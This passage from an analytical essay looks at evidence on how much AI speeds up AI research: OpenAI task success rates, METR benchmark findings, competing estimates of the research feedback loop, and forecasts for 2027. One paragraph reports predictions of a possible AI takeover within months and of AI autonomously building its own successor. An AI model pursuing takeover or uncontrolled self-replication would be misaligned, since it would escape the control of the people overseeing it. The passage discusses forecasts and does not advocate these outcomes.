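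His main evidence about present systems comes from OpenAI, which sorted its internal research tasks by how long a person would need. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and the result for July alone was about the same.

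On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks equally reliably. Naam extrapolated from the Epoch index to estimate about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from real research. He acknowledged that the tasks differ, but the gap is too large to ignore. Benchmark results overstate how long AI can work alone on research inside a company.

The same data are weaker evidence that the loop itself is weak. Staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some improvement. More importantly, METR found that most of AI's help at Anthropic comes from assisting people rather than working alone. An assistant that needs correcting on a fifth of its tasks can still save its users a lot of time.

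Naam agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they disagree about how far short it fell. In the calibration, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be if research effort rises fourfold, and about one-seventh as strong if effort rises 1.4-fold. The lower figure is within Naam's range. Better measurements of how much AI helps with whole research projects would therefore resolve much of their disagreement.

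Several people have drawn more urgent conclusions. Amodei was already calling for a slower pace in September, while METR was still at work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that after METR's findings Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. thezvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat less than even. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had given a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor autonomously, though even that would not guarantee runaway growth.

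METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Forecasts of very fast progress in 2027 depend on the pace continuing to rise beyond the doubling so far. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year will again bring about as much progress as two earlier years, but if the pace doubles again, it will bring about as much as four. One year of data, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speedup, isn't enough to tell whether the pace rose once or will keep rising.
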